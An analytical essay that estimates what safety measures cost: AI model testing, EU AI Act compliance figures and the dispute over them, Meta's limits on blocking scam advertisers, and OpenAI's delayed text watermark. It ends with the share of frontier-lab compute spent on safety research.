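The cost of testing also depends on the price of the model being tested. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that the same difficult test would cost $1,265 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1. An outside tester pays roughly those prices, while a developer testing its own model pays only for the compute.

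A $46,000 round of tests costs almost nothing per query when spread over 100 billion queries. For a specialised model that answers only a million, the tests cost 4.6 cents per query, more than four times the one-cent price. The model would need to answer 460 million queries for the tests to cost 1% of its sales.

For a large developer, the delay usually costs more than the tests. A model with $1bn in annual sales earns about $19m a week, over 400 times the $46,000. Outside testers often get little more than a week. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists eight days for one group's tests of GPT-5.5 and two weeks for another's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

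Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks for testing, and that larger tests are becoming too expensive to build. Both complaints can be true even though the tests look cheap beside a $400m training bill, because a small research group pays for its tests from a much smaller budget.

### One model or twenty

Firms usually release several versions of a model, including faster, smaller and specialised variants, and update them every few months. Suppose a full programme of tests, including specialists' time, costs $5m. Testing 20 variants in full would cost $100m, or 10% of $1bn in sales. If the firm instead tested one in full and ran a $250,000 check on each of the other 19, it would spend $9.75m. The average cost per variant would fall from $5m to just under $0.5m, but the total would still be almost twice the cost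 of testing a single model.

The shorter check may be enough for a variant that gives the same answers faster, but it may not be for one that has had further training. Such training raised the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a variant of Kimi K3, from 33% to 81% on Moonshot's hacking test. A firm that relied on its tests of Kimi K3 would have missed most of the variant's hacking ability.

The cost of data filtering is easier to share across models, because every variant built on the same pretrained model starts without the material the filter removed. A $3.3m filter shared by 20 variants costs about $166,000 per variant. The developer still has to filter any data it adds in later training. In O'Brien and colleagues' project, filtering the data for the final stage of training took about a ninth of the compute needed to filter the main body of text.

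## The EU AI Act: costs per system, per company and for Europe

A developer can spread the cost of testing a model over every product that uses it, but a law may require separate checks for each use. The European Union's AI Act imposes a few duties on all kinds of AI, such as marking AI-generated content, but its heaviest duties apply to particular uses. The Act classifies a system that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers as "high-risk", but usually not one that uses the same model to draft advertisements.

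The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must use suitable training data, keep records, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. According to the think tank ITIF (2021), the Commission's draft also requires the provider to have a quality-management system (company-wide procedures for designing, checking and correcting products), write technical documentation, pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements, register the system and monitor it after launch.

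The Commission published that draft in April 2021, and a dispute over its cost soon followed. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, had prepared the Commission's cost estimate in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. In July, Mueller, an analyst at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, used their numbers to reach a much larger total in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also warned that a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied in September, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), that the Center had misused the study.

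| Figure | What it counts | Set against | Share of AI covered | What firms already do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €29,277, or 17% | Yearly cost of five requirements | €170,000 to develop one system | The system in question | None of it |
| €18,629, or 11% | The same | The same | The same | Some of it, by 2025 |
| Up to €401,450 | First-year cost of quality management and one product's assessment | One company with 100 staff | Its only product | No quality-management system |
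| €31bn | 17% of AI investment, 2021–25 | The EU economy | All AI | None of it |
| €2.4bn | Cost of the five requirements, 2021–25 | The EU economy | 10% | Some of it |

### One system and its users

Renda and colleagues estimated how long each task would take a normally efficient firm. Meeting the five requirements would take 343 hours, which would cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. Data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time brought the total to €29,277 a year. The 17% is that total divided by €170,000, the team's assumed cost of developing an average system.

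Most experts at the team's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the cost would be about €53,000, or 31% of the same €170,000.

The 17% figure also comes from dividing a yearly cost by a one-time development cost. If the full €29,277 recurred every year for five years, it would total 86% of the development cost. The study is unclear about whether the full amount recurs, because it also describes the sum as covering a system's whole life.

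Renda and colleagues scaled up the estimate by applying the same percentage to cheap and expensive systems. A €5,000 system, the cheapest they mention, would therefore cost €861 to bring into compliance, which pays for 27 hours of work. Somebody still has to read the same law and write most of the same documents as for an expensive system, so the average percentage probably understates the burden on cheap ones.

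A new conformity assessment adds €23,000, of which €18,200 goes to outside assessors. The €23,000 is 13.5% of the cost of developing the system, as the study's conclusion states. An earlier page incorrectly lists it as 13.5% of the compliance costs, when it is 79% of them.

Assessment costs as a share of sales depend on how many deployments one assessment can cover. In one of the study's examples, a developer sells the same system to three customers for €50,000 each. One assessment covering all three costs 15% of the developer's sales. But if each customer retrains the system on its own data, the assessors may have to check each version. Three assessments would cost €69,000, or 46% of sales, even though the developer built only one system.

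### From €29,277 to €31 billion

Mueller's total of €31bn is 17% of EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025, which adds up to €182bn in the faster-growing of the study's two market forecasts. The table shows the total after changing one assumption at a time, using the study's yearly figures.

| Assumptions | EU cost of the five requirements, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| The Act covers all AI, firms do none of the work already, and the market grows fast | €31.3bn |
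| The Act covers only 10% of AI | €3.1bn |
| Firms also do some of the work already | €2.4bn |
| The market also grows more slowly | €1.0bn |

The cost depends mostly on the share of AI that counts as high-risk. Reducing that share from 100% to 10% removes €28bn, while the other two changes together remove about €2bn. The two sides more or less agreed on the importance of this share. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said that the debate depended on what fraction of systems the law would classify as high-risk.

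CEPS was right that 100% was indefensible. The Center's own report put about 35% of the economy in high-risk sectors, which would have made the total about €11bn. Even 35% is probably too high, because the Act regulates particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, the draft covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not every program a school buys. The 10% figure was also an assumption, though it was within the 5% to 15% that the Commission expected. That range gives a total of €1.6bn to €4.7bn if firms aren't already doing any of the required work.

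The Center also said that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%, but that doesn't follow from a 17% overhead. A firm with a fixed budget would build about 15% less if all its systems were high-risk, and about 2% less if a tenth were. Firms might instead cancel projects or raise their budgets, and we can't tell which from the overhead alone.

Of the study's lower totals, €2.4bn excludes conformity assessments and €4.4bn includes them. Neither includes the cost of setting up quality-management systems. In the article on ITIF's website that quotes Mueller, Commission staff said that including this cost would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have quality-management systems.

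Headlines reported the €31bn without comparing it to anything. The EU produces roughly €18tn of goods and services a year, so even the study's highest estimate for 2025, €11.4bn, would be about 0.06% of output. That percentage is little help in judging whether a small company could pay its part.

### One product or fifty

The figure of €400,000 for a company is better supported than CEPS's reply implied. The study estimates a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees, one product and no quality-management system, on top of the €29,277 for the five requirements. CEPS suggested that the Center had simply added a set-up cost of €330,000 to a yearly cost of €71,400, but the study adds them too. Most of the numbers came from one expert in medical software at Philips, and six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought them the most realistic estimates.

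The Center applied the figure too broadly. According to Tech Monitor, its report used €400,000 for businesses with up to 50 employees or €10m in turnover, but the study gives €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. In its press release, the Center also referred to firms that "deploy" a high-risk system, but the developer of a certified system, rather than the firm that buys it, normally has to set up quality management for it. The developer may pass on part of the cost in its price.

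For the company in the study, up to €363,950 of the first-year cost is for the company as a whole, and €37,500 is for its one product. If the same company had fifty products, it would pay about €2.2m, or €45,000 per product. That is 26% of the €170,000 development cost per product, compared with 236% when the company has one product.

A company with fifty products would probably have more staff, and the study assumes that about half of the set-up cost rises with the number of employees. If the company had 1,000 employees and still spent €37,500 on each product, its total cost including set-up would be about €71,000 per product, less than a fifth of what the one-product company pays.

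A company that already has a quality-management system has to upgrade it and have it audited again, at a one-off cost of up to €174,800 including its first product. The study's table also includes the same €71,400 a year as for a newcomer, although according to the text, €62,400 of this is for work such a company would do anyway. Without that €62,400, the first-year cost is at most €183,800, less than half of the newcomer's.

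The number of companies therefore also affects Europe's total. At 10% coverage, the faster market forecast implies about 39,000 high-risk systems in 2025, each worth €170,000. If each one came from a different company with no quality-management system, the first-year cost would be as much as €15.6bn. If each company made fifty, it would be about €1.7bn, at the lower figure of €45,000 per product. The Commission's staff had good reason not to count a full set-up cost for every system, but they left that cost out altogether, even though it is the one most likely to keep a newcomer out of the market.

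Critics then compared the €400,000 with profit. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, claimed that the cost would take 40% of the profit of a firm with €10m in turnover and a 10% profit margin. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) had already traced this claim to the Center. The same sum is 4% of the firm's turnover. The 40% is correct for the first year, but the cost falls to about 7% of profit in later years, and the five-year average is 14%. An established firm might finance this with a loan, but a start-up with no profit may be unable to do so.

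### The figures without their conditions

Researchers still use the 2021 figures, usually without the conditions attached to them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a paper on legal ways around the Act, says that compliance may cost up to €400,000 for some systems. "Put differently", it continues, the Act may add up to 17% to development costs. The two figures would be equal only for a system that cost about €2.4m to develop, but the €400,000 in the 2021 study is for a company whose one product cost €170,000.

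Marino and Lane (2026) repeat both figures in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*. They give the 17% as a share of a system's "total expense", a larger denominator than its development cost. They attribute the €400,000 to "some types of AI systems", though in the study it depends mainly on the type of company. Both this paper and Marino's earlier paper keep the words "up to" or "as much as". Neither mentions the quality-management system, the size of the company, the first year, or the work that firms already do, so a reader might easily conclude that every high-risk system costs €400,000.

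The €31bn is harder to trace. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* has that figure in its headline, but its text quotes an estimate from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the Act would cost €3.3bn a year. At that rate, costs would take more than nine years to reach €31bn.

### Later deadlines and the omnibus savings

All these forecasts assumed that the high-risk duties would apply by now, but the duties have not yet begun. The EU postponed them in 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October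 2026, and the others are still in preparation.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a newer Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The estimate covers systems that already fall under product-safety and quality-management rules, so it assumes that firms have many of the expensive compliance processes in place. Compliance would cost more for other systems.

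The first deadline moved 16 months later. A newcomer that would have complied from August 2026 avoids about €95,000 in recurring quality-management costs over those 16 months, but still has to pay for the set-up later. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

When the European Commission proposed the omnibus, it gave the savings as totals for European business, not per system or per company. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it promised up to €5bn in lower administrative costs by 2029. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a figure of up to €6.055bn in the supporting documents. Both totals cover several years, and the wider package also changed rules on data and cybersecurity, so neither shows what the provider of one high-risk system would save.

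Eunews (2025) reports one estimate for the AI Act alone. Simpler technical documentation would save small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" (up to 750 employees under the proposal) at least €225m a year. That is about €5,800 for each of the 39,000 high-risk systems implied by the 2021 study, which is more than the €4,800 the study allowed for preparing the entire technical file. The Commission may now expect more systems or costlier paperwork, or may be counting systems from earlier years, but the total alone doesn't show which.

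Relief for smaller firms addresses the problem of the company with one product, but its value also depends on how much protection is lost. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025) criticises the Commission for proposing cuts without a rigorous analysis of their effects, and the Jacques Delors Centre argues that the package should have had an impact assessment first.

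### Less data, but little extra cost

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018, so economists can measure its effects on firms instead of forecasting them. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. They found that the law led European firms to store 26% less data but raised their production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

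Both figures can be true because the 26% is a share of the data that firms would otherwise have stored, while the 0.1% to 0.6% is a share of their total production spending. A furniture maker that deletes a quarter of its customer records still buys the same wood and pays the same carpenters. It will also delete the least useful records first, so it loses less than a quarter of their value.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that firms behaved as if data had become about 20% more expensive. The effect on a firm's total costs depends on how much of them goes to data. As an illustration, the increase would add 0.1% to total costs if data made up 0.5% of them, and 0.6% if it made up 3%. Data would make up a much larger share at a company that sells data analysis, so the same law could hurt it badly.

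Estimates like this one treat the law as a higher price for data, so they can also miss legal fees and other fixed costs. Renda and colleagues cite a consultancy's estimate that the GDPR cost £300 to £450 per employee, or €330 to €495 by their conversion. For a company with 100 employees and €9m in yearly costs, that adds 0.4% to 0.6%.

The AI Act could have a similarly small effect on total costs. If a company spends 2% of its budget on AI and a tenth of that goes to high-risk systems, a 17% overhead on those systems adds about 0.03% to its costs. Its managers might still cancel a high-risk project, because they would compare the 17% with the project's expected earnings. Some firms told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated systems. Each system they gave up would reduce Europe's total compliance costs, whether it would have helped or harmed people.

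## Advertiser checks and text watermarks: measures judged by lost revenue

Most of the AI Act's costs are money that firms spend on staff, assessors and paperwork. Other measures cost fairly little to run, but a firm may still reject them because it expects to lose sales. Lost revenue is harder to estimate than spending because it depends on what customers and competitors do. Meta's checks on advertisers and OpenAI's watermark for AI-written text are two well-documented cases. Both companies could have introduced their measure, and both had some idea of how much business they might lose.

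### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses automated systems to estimate how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster. In late 2025 Reuters published a series of articles, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes website, based on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16bn, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. About $7bn a year came from a narrower group of scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud.

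According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135m out of $90bn. The manager in charge called such limits "revenue guardrails". This one included revenue lost from honest advertisements blocked by mistake as well as from fraudulent ones.

Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a newer figure.

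If the team did treat $135m as a limit for the half-year, it had little room to act. That is less than 4% of the $3.5bn that Meta earned every six months from scam advertisements it thought carried a higher legal risk. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together brought in $67m a month, so losing their revenue for two months would have used up almost the whole limit.

A limit of this kind also lets a company with more fraud stop after removing a smaller share of it. A platform that gets 10% of its revenue from fraud reaches the 0.15% limit after removing 1.5% of that fraud, while one that gets only 0.3% from fraud can remove half.

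These figures assume that Meta loses all the income from a blocked advertisement. But Meta sells its advertising space by auction, so another advertiser will often take the space for a little less. If the next bidder pays 80% as much, blocking $135m of advertisements costs Meta $27m, and a $135m limit on the net loss would let the team block $675m. It is unclear whether Meta counted the gross or the net loss.

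Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. However, its total revenue rose from $164.5bn in 2024 to over $200bn in 2025, and 7.3% of $200bn is $14.6bn. Meeting the 2025 target would therefore have reduced the share by 28% but the dollar amount by only about 12%.

A campaign against fraud from China shows how much more Meta could do. Chinese advertisers spent $18.4bn with Meta in 2024 to reach people abroad, and the company calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Those ten percentage points were worth about $1.8bn a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue, about seven times the later guardrail. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said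 the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

### The 95% threshold

Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems are at least 95% certain that the advertiser is committing fraud. Suppose that leaving a fraudster on the platform does harm H, and banning an honest advertiser does harm L. If p is the probability of fraud, a ban is worthwhile when:

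p × H > (1 − p) × L

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when L is 19 times H. If banning and doing nothing were the only options, Meta's rule would make sense only if a mistaken ban did 19 times as much harm as a missed fraudster. A mistaken ban can do serious harm, since a small shop may get most of its customers through Facebook, but the ratio is unlikely to be that high if H includes everything the victims lost.

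As a third option, Meta charges suspected fraudsters more to win an auction, so they buy fewer advertisements but pay more for each one. Stone said that in tests of this policy, scam reports fell and overall advertising revenue fell slightly.

If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being a fraudster and each spend $10,000 a month, on average 90 are fraudsters and ten are honest. Meta would ban none of them. Banning them all would cost Meta $1m a month if it counts all the lost revenue, or $100,000 if it leaves out the income from fraud. The ban would also impose a cost on the ten honest businesses.

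Meta also seems to have tolerated more repeat offences from more valuable accounts. Reuters reported that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could get more than 500 strikes and stay open.

### The price of verifying every advertiser

Anyone with a user account can buy most kinds of ads on Meta's platforms, and a banned fraudster can open another account. Universal verification would require every advertiser to pass an identity check before buying ads. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2bn to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, because it would have to block advertisers who remained unverified. Based on 2024 revenue, that loss would be up to $7.9bn, bringing the first-year total to as much as $9.9bn.

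The documents also show that a company that checks advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Stone said that, regardless of cost, Meta turned the company down because its checks took too long.

More than 9 million small businesses use Meta's AI tools for making advertisements, according to PPC Land, so the company has at least that many advertisers. Checking 9 million of them at $20 each would cost $180m, less than a tenth of the $2bn estimate. That estimate presumably includes staff, software and repeated checks on people who keep opening new accounts.

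Even $20 may be a lot for some customers. It is 40% of what a local shop pays for a single $50 advertisement, but almost nothing for Shein and Temu, two Chinese retailers that together spent $17m a day. Meta also sells businesses a verified badge, with customer support, for up to $349.99 a month. Its managers worried that universal verification would reduce those sales too.

### Fines and victims' losses

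Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1bn over scam advertisements, and verifying advertisers looks like a bad bargain compared with that sum. According to an internal document from November 2024, the $3.5bn Meta earned every six months from the legally riskier scams almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

A government can change this result by choosing another unit for the fine. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta calculated that advertisements breaking its rules brought in $342m a year there, about 18% of its advertising sales, which implies total sales of about $1.9bn. Fines for 29 unverified scam advertisements a day would have equalled that total. Meta's staff concluded that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. The company complied, and Taiwan fined it only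 about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets its maximum fine as a share of the whole firm's revenue. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the act through its handling of scam advertisements. Meta rejected the finding. If the Commission confirms it, Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). That is about $12bn on 2025 revenue, slightly more than the highest first-year cost of verification on the same revenue, $11.6bn. But a company that saw a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine would count it as only $1.2bn, and verification could reduce its sales every year.

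In an internal analysis, Meta also estimated that rules in Europe and Britain making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3bn, according to the Reuters article that Carrier Management reprinted.

Victims' losses are harder to count. Americans reported losing $2.1bn in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) by the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) puts the losses at $794m for Facebook, $425m for WhatsApp and $234m for Instagram, or about $1.45bn for Meta's apps.

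The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If the same share of the money lost went unreported, Americans' true losses through Meta's apps would be about $30bn. That estimate is probably too high, because people who lose a lot have more reason to complain.

| Compared with | $2bn to introduce verification | Up to $9.9bn, including lost sales |
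|---|---|---|
| At least 9 million advertisers | Up to $222 each | Up to $1,100 each |
| Meta's 2024 revenue, $164.5bn | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Expected fines, up to $1bn | At least 2 times | About 10 times |
| Possible liability in Europe and Britain, up to $9.3bn | 22% | 106% |
| Reported US losses through Meta's apps, $1.45bn | 1.4 times | 6.8 times |
| The same losses if only 4.8% are reported, $30bn | 7% | 33% |

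The last two rows compare the cost with all the losses, but verification would prevent only some of them. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29%. Many scams begin with messages or free posts, which advertiser checks don't cover. If half of the reported losses began with paid advertisements and those losses fell by 29%, Americans would save about $210m a year. True losses would need to be about 9.5 times the reported ones for the savings to cover $2bn in a single year, or about 1.9 times if the $2bn paid for five years of verification. Both multiples seem plausible given how few people complain, and the calculation leaves out victims in every other country.

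### Where the blocked advertisements went

Meta ran those tests in places such as Taiwan and Singapore, which require verification. Its systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, so the company recovered much of the lost revenue. Meta's staff noted that the harm shifted to those countries.

The measure was a success for Taiwan. Its government told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment-scam advertisements by 96%, although it had also introduced its own AI scanning system and a reporting portal. The worldwide benefit was smaller because some of the scam advertisements moved to other countries and found victims there. A worldwide rule would prevent this, so it would cost Meta more than the national tests suggest and would probably protect more people.

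Meta has since expanded its checks and aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March (Meta, 2026). When asked why the goal was not 100%, it told The Record that verification worked best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Meta says the checks will cover the riskiest categories and the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

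Meta's target leaves a tenth of its revenue unverified. That is about $20bn, more than the $16bn it once expected from scams and banned goods, so Meta could in principle reach the target without verifying any fraudsters. Whether the target protects anyone depends on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, which is a much harder target than 90% of revenue because a few large companies supply a big share of the revenue and are easy to verify.

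### Should lost income from fraud count as a cost?

Meta's finance staff have to include this income in their forecasts. The company has told investors that its work against illicit advertising reduces revenue and that the future effect "may be material". A sudden drop in revenue could also disrupt its spending plans, which might justify phasing in a measure over a year or two.

The income Meta loses from scam advertisements should not count as a cost in deciding whether advertiser checks are worthwhile. Fraudsters buy these advertisements largely with money taken from victims. If Meta loses $100 because a scam never runs, nobody has lost anything they had a right to. A pawnshop that stops buying stolen watches also loses income, but few people would count that loss as a cost of preventing theft.

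Counting this income also makes safety look more expensive as the harm grows, because a platform that earns more from scams loses more by stopping them. A baseline in which the company enforces its own rules removes the problem, since those rules already ban the advertisements.

Some of the lost revenue should still count. Verification would turn away honest businesses that lacked the right papers or didn't want the trouble, which would hurt both them and Meta. If half of the $7.9bn in lost revenue came from fraud, excluding that half would cut the first-year cost of verification from $9.9bn to about $5.9bn, or 3.6% of 2024 revenue. The cost would fall further if other advertisers bought the empty space. Meta's estimate of losing up to 4.8% of revenue does not separate fraudulent from honest advertising, so the true loss could be anywhere below that figure.

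### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI's case is different because the customers it feared losing were mostly legitimate. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. At each step, a language model usually has several plausible next tokens and picks among them partly at random. The watermark uses a secret key to steer those choices slightly. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern more often than expected by chance. The detector needs more than a single sentence, which contains too few choices to test.

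By 2024 OpenAI had debated for about two years whether to release a watermarking tool that detects text written by ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year, and Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes one insider as saying, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the tool's accuracy at 99.9% when ChatGPT has written enough new text.

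A watermark costs almost nothing to run, because the model produces the same number of tokens and only chooses them differently. Anthropic, which now watermarks text from new models, states in *How Claude's text watermarking works* that its method needs no extra tokens, adds no expense and has no practical effect on quality. As a share of the price of a query, a watermark therefore costs even less than Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, which add 1%.

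The possible loss of customers looked much larger. Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of two surveys OpenAI carried out in April 2023. In one, people around the world, including teachers and readers who would benefit from detection, supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The other surveyed ChatGPT users, the customers OpenAI stood to lose. Of these, 69% thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

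The lost revenue also depends on whether users cut back or cancel, and on how they pay. If 30% of users cut their use by a tenth, total use falls by 3%. For the invented model with $1bn in annual sales, that is a loss of $30m if customers pay by the query. If they pay a fixed subscription and keep it, the firm loses no revenue and saves some compute. If all 30% cancelled, it would lose $300m. We can't tell from the survey which would happen, and people often don't do what they say in surveys they will.

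### False accusations and easy evasion

OpenAI gave other reasons for holding the tool back. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, it described the watermark as highly accurate, even against some paraphrasing, but easy to remove by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that the watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in English as a second language. Even a low false alarm rate would also produce many false alarms across a large volume of text.

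Newer figures support some of these concerns. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's current watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduces detection to 17%. The 99.9% figure reported in 2024 applied to longer text and perhaps to a different method.

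Suppose a school checks 10,000 passages of this length and ChatGPT wrote 2,000 of them. The detector would correctly flag about 1,600 and wrongly flag 80, so about one flag in 20 would be false. If ChatGPT wrote only 100, the detector would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 99. If users then changed a quarter of the words in those 100 passages, it would catch only 17 of them, and 85% of the flags would be false. The detector would do better on longer essays. But a false accusation harms the student, and that harm appears in OpenAI's accounts only if the student stops using ChatGPT.

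Google had already tested a watermark, SynthID-Text, on real users. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) compared ratings of nearly 20 million answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, some of them watermarked, and found no significant difference in how often users gave an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The trial is strong evidence that a watermark need not make answers worse. This is compatible with OpenAI's survey, which asked what people would do if they knew that others could detect the watermark, rather than how good the answers were.

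### When every rival has to watermark

The survey question included a rival without a watermark, and that condition matters a great deal. Suppose two firms each have $1bn in sales, and if only one of them uses a watermark, it loses 3% of its sales to the other. The table shows the first firm's sales.

| | Rival doesn't watermark | Rival watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't watermark | $1bn | $1.03bn |
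| Firm watermarks | $970m | $1bn |

Whatever its rival does, each firm earns $30m more without a watermark, so neither will choose to use one. But if a law requires both to use one, each still earns $1bn. Proposals for laboratories to observe a waiting period together rely partly on the same reasoning.

Real markets have more than two firms, and some users would move to a model they can run themselves. Willison argued in 2024 that watermarking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could easily find a model without a watermark. A rule that applies to every firm fixes most of the competitive disadvantage but only part of the ineffectiveness, since a person who downloads a model can usually remove or disable its watermark.

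Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine, although systems already on the market have a transition period. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* describes a voluntary code that helps companies comply. The code covers text as well as images, audio and video, where marking is technically feasible.

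The large companies have applied the rule differently. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic marks text from new models everywhere it offers Claude. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks, but that businesses reaching its models through an interface could choose whether to use the watermark. OpenAI's explanation, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

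Within the EU, a ChatGPT user who dislikes watermarks therefore gains little by switching to a new Claude model. Elsewhere, Anthropic applies a watermark that its largest rival does not apply to ordinary users, which is roughly the situation OpenAI's survey described. A TechRadar headline quoted a prediction that Claude was about to start "hemorrhaging customers". Anthropic's total revenue can't confirm or refute this, because customers come and go for many other reasons. A better test would compare cancellations before and after the change, in the EU and outside it.

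California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, does less to make companies compete on equal terms for text. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text, so an American student can still choose a chatbot that doesn't mark its text. The student may have little to fear from a marked one for now, because OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. That lowers the risk of false accusations and gives customers less reason to leave, but it also keeps most teachers from using the watermark yet.

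## Safety's share of a laboratory's compute

Safety research has no price per query and rarely drives customers away, but it competes with other research for chips. People who want to know how much a laboratory invests in safety therefore often ask what share of its compute goes there. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had at the time to safety over four years. On plausible assumptions, that comes to 2% or less of the compute the company will have used by the end of that period.

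### Anthropic's 6%

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips leave purchase records and usage logs, whereas an outsider can't easily check how hard a research team is working.

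The 6% covers one week, 13–20 July 2026. Anthropic also put safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research, where AI systems do much of the work themselves, at about 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12% as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, which would not be a measure of safety work. If the 12% is safety's share, safety made up about twice as much of AI-driven research compute as of R&D compute overall. AI-driven research would also have used at most about half of R&D compute, because 12% of half is already the full 6%.

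Anthropic calls its figures conservative because they leave out some safety work. It classed work with mixed purposes as capability research, meaning research that makes models more able, and much safety work has mixed purposes. For example, the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT made the model less likely to produce harmful text and also much more useful to customers, so Anthropic's rule would probably class it as capability research. If a tenth of the other 94% had mixed purposes, counting that tenth as safety would raise the share from 6% to about 15%. Anthropic also left out its safeguard classifiers, which run while the company serves customers.

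A single week may not be typical. Suppose a large training run was using 40% of R&D compute that week. After it finished and before another began, the same safety work would make up 10% of the compute in use.

The earlier estimates for Anthropic put its compute spending at close to $40bn a year in the third quarter of 2026. If about 60% of that went to R&D, as in 2025, and the July week was typical, safety research uses about $1.4bn of compute a year. That is 3.6% of the company's compute spending and 2.1% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace.

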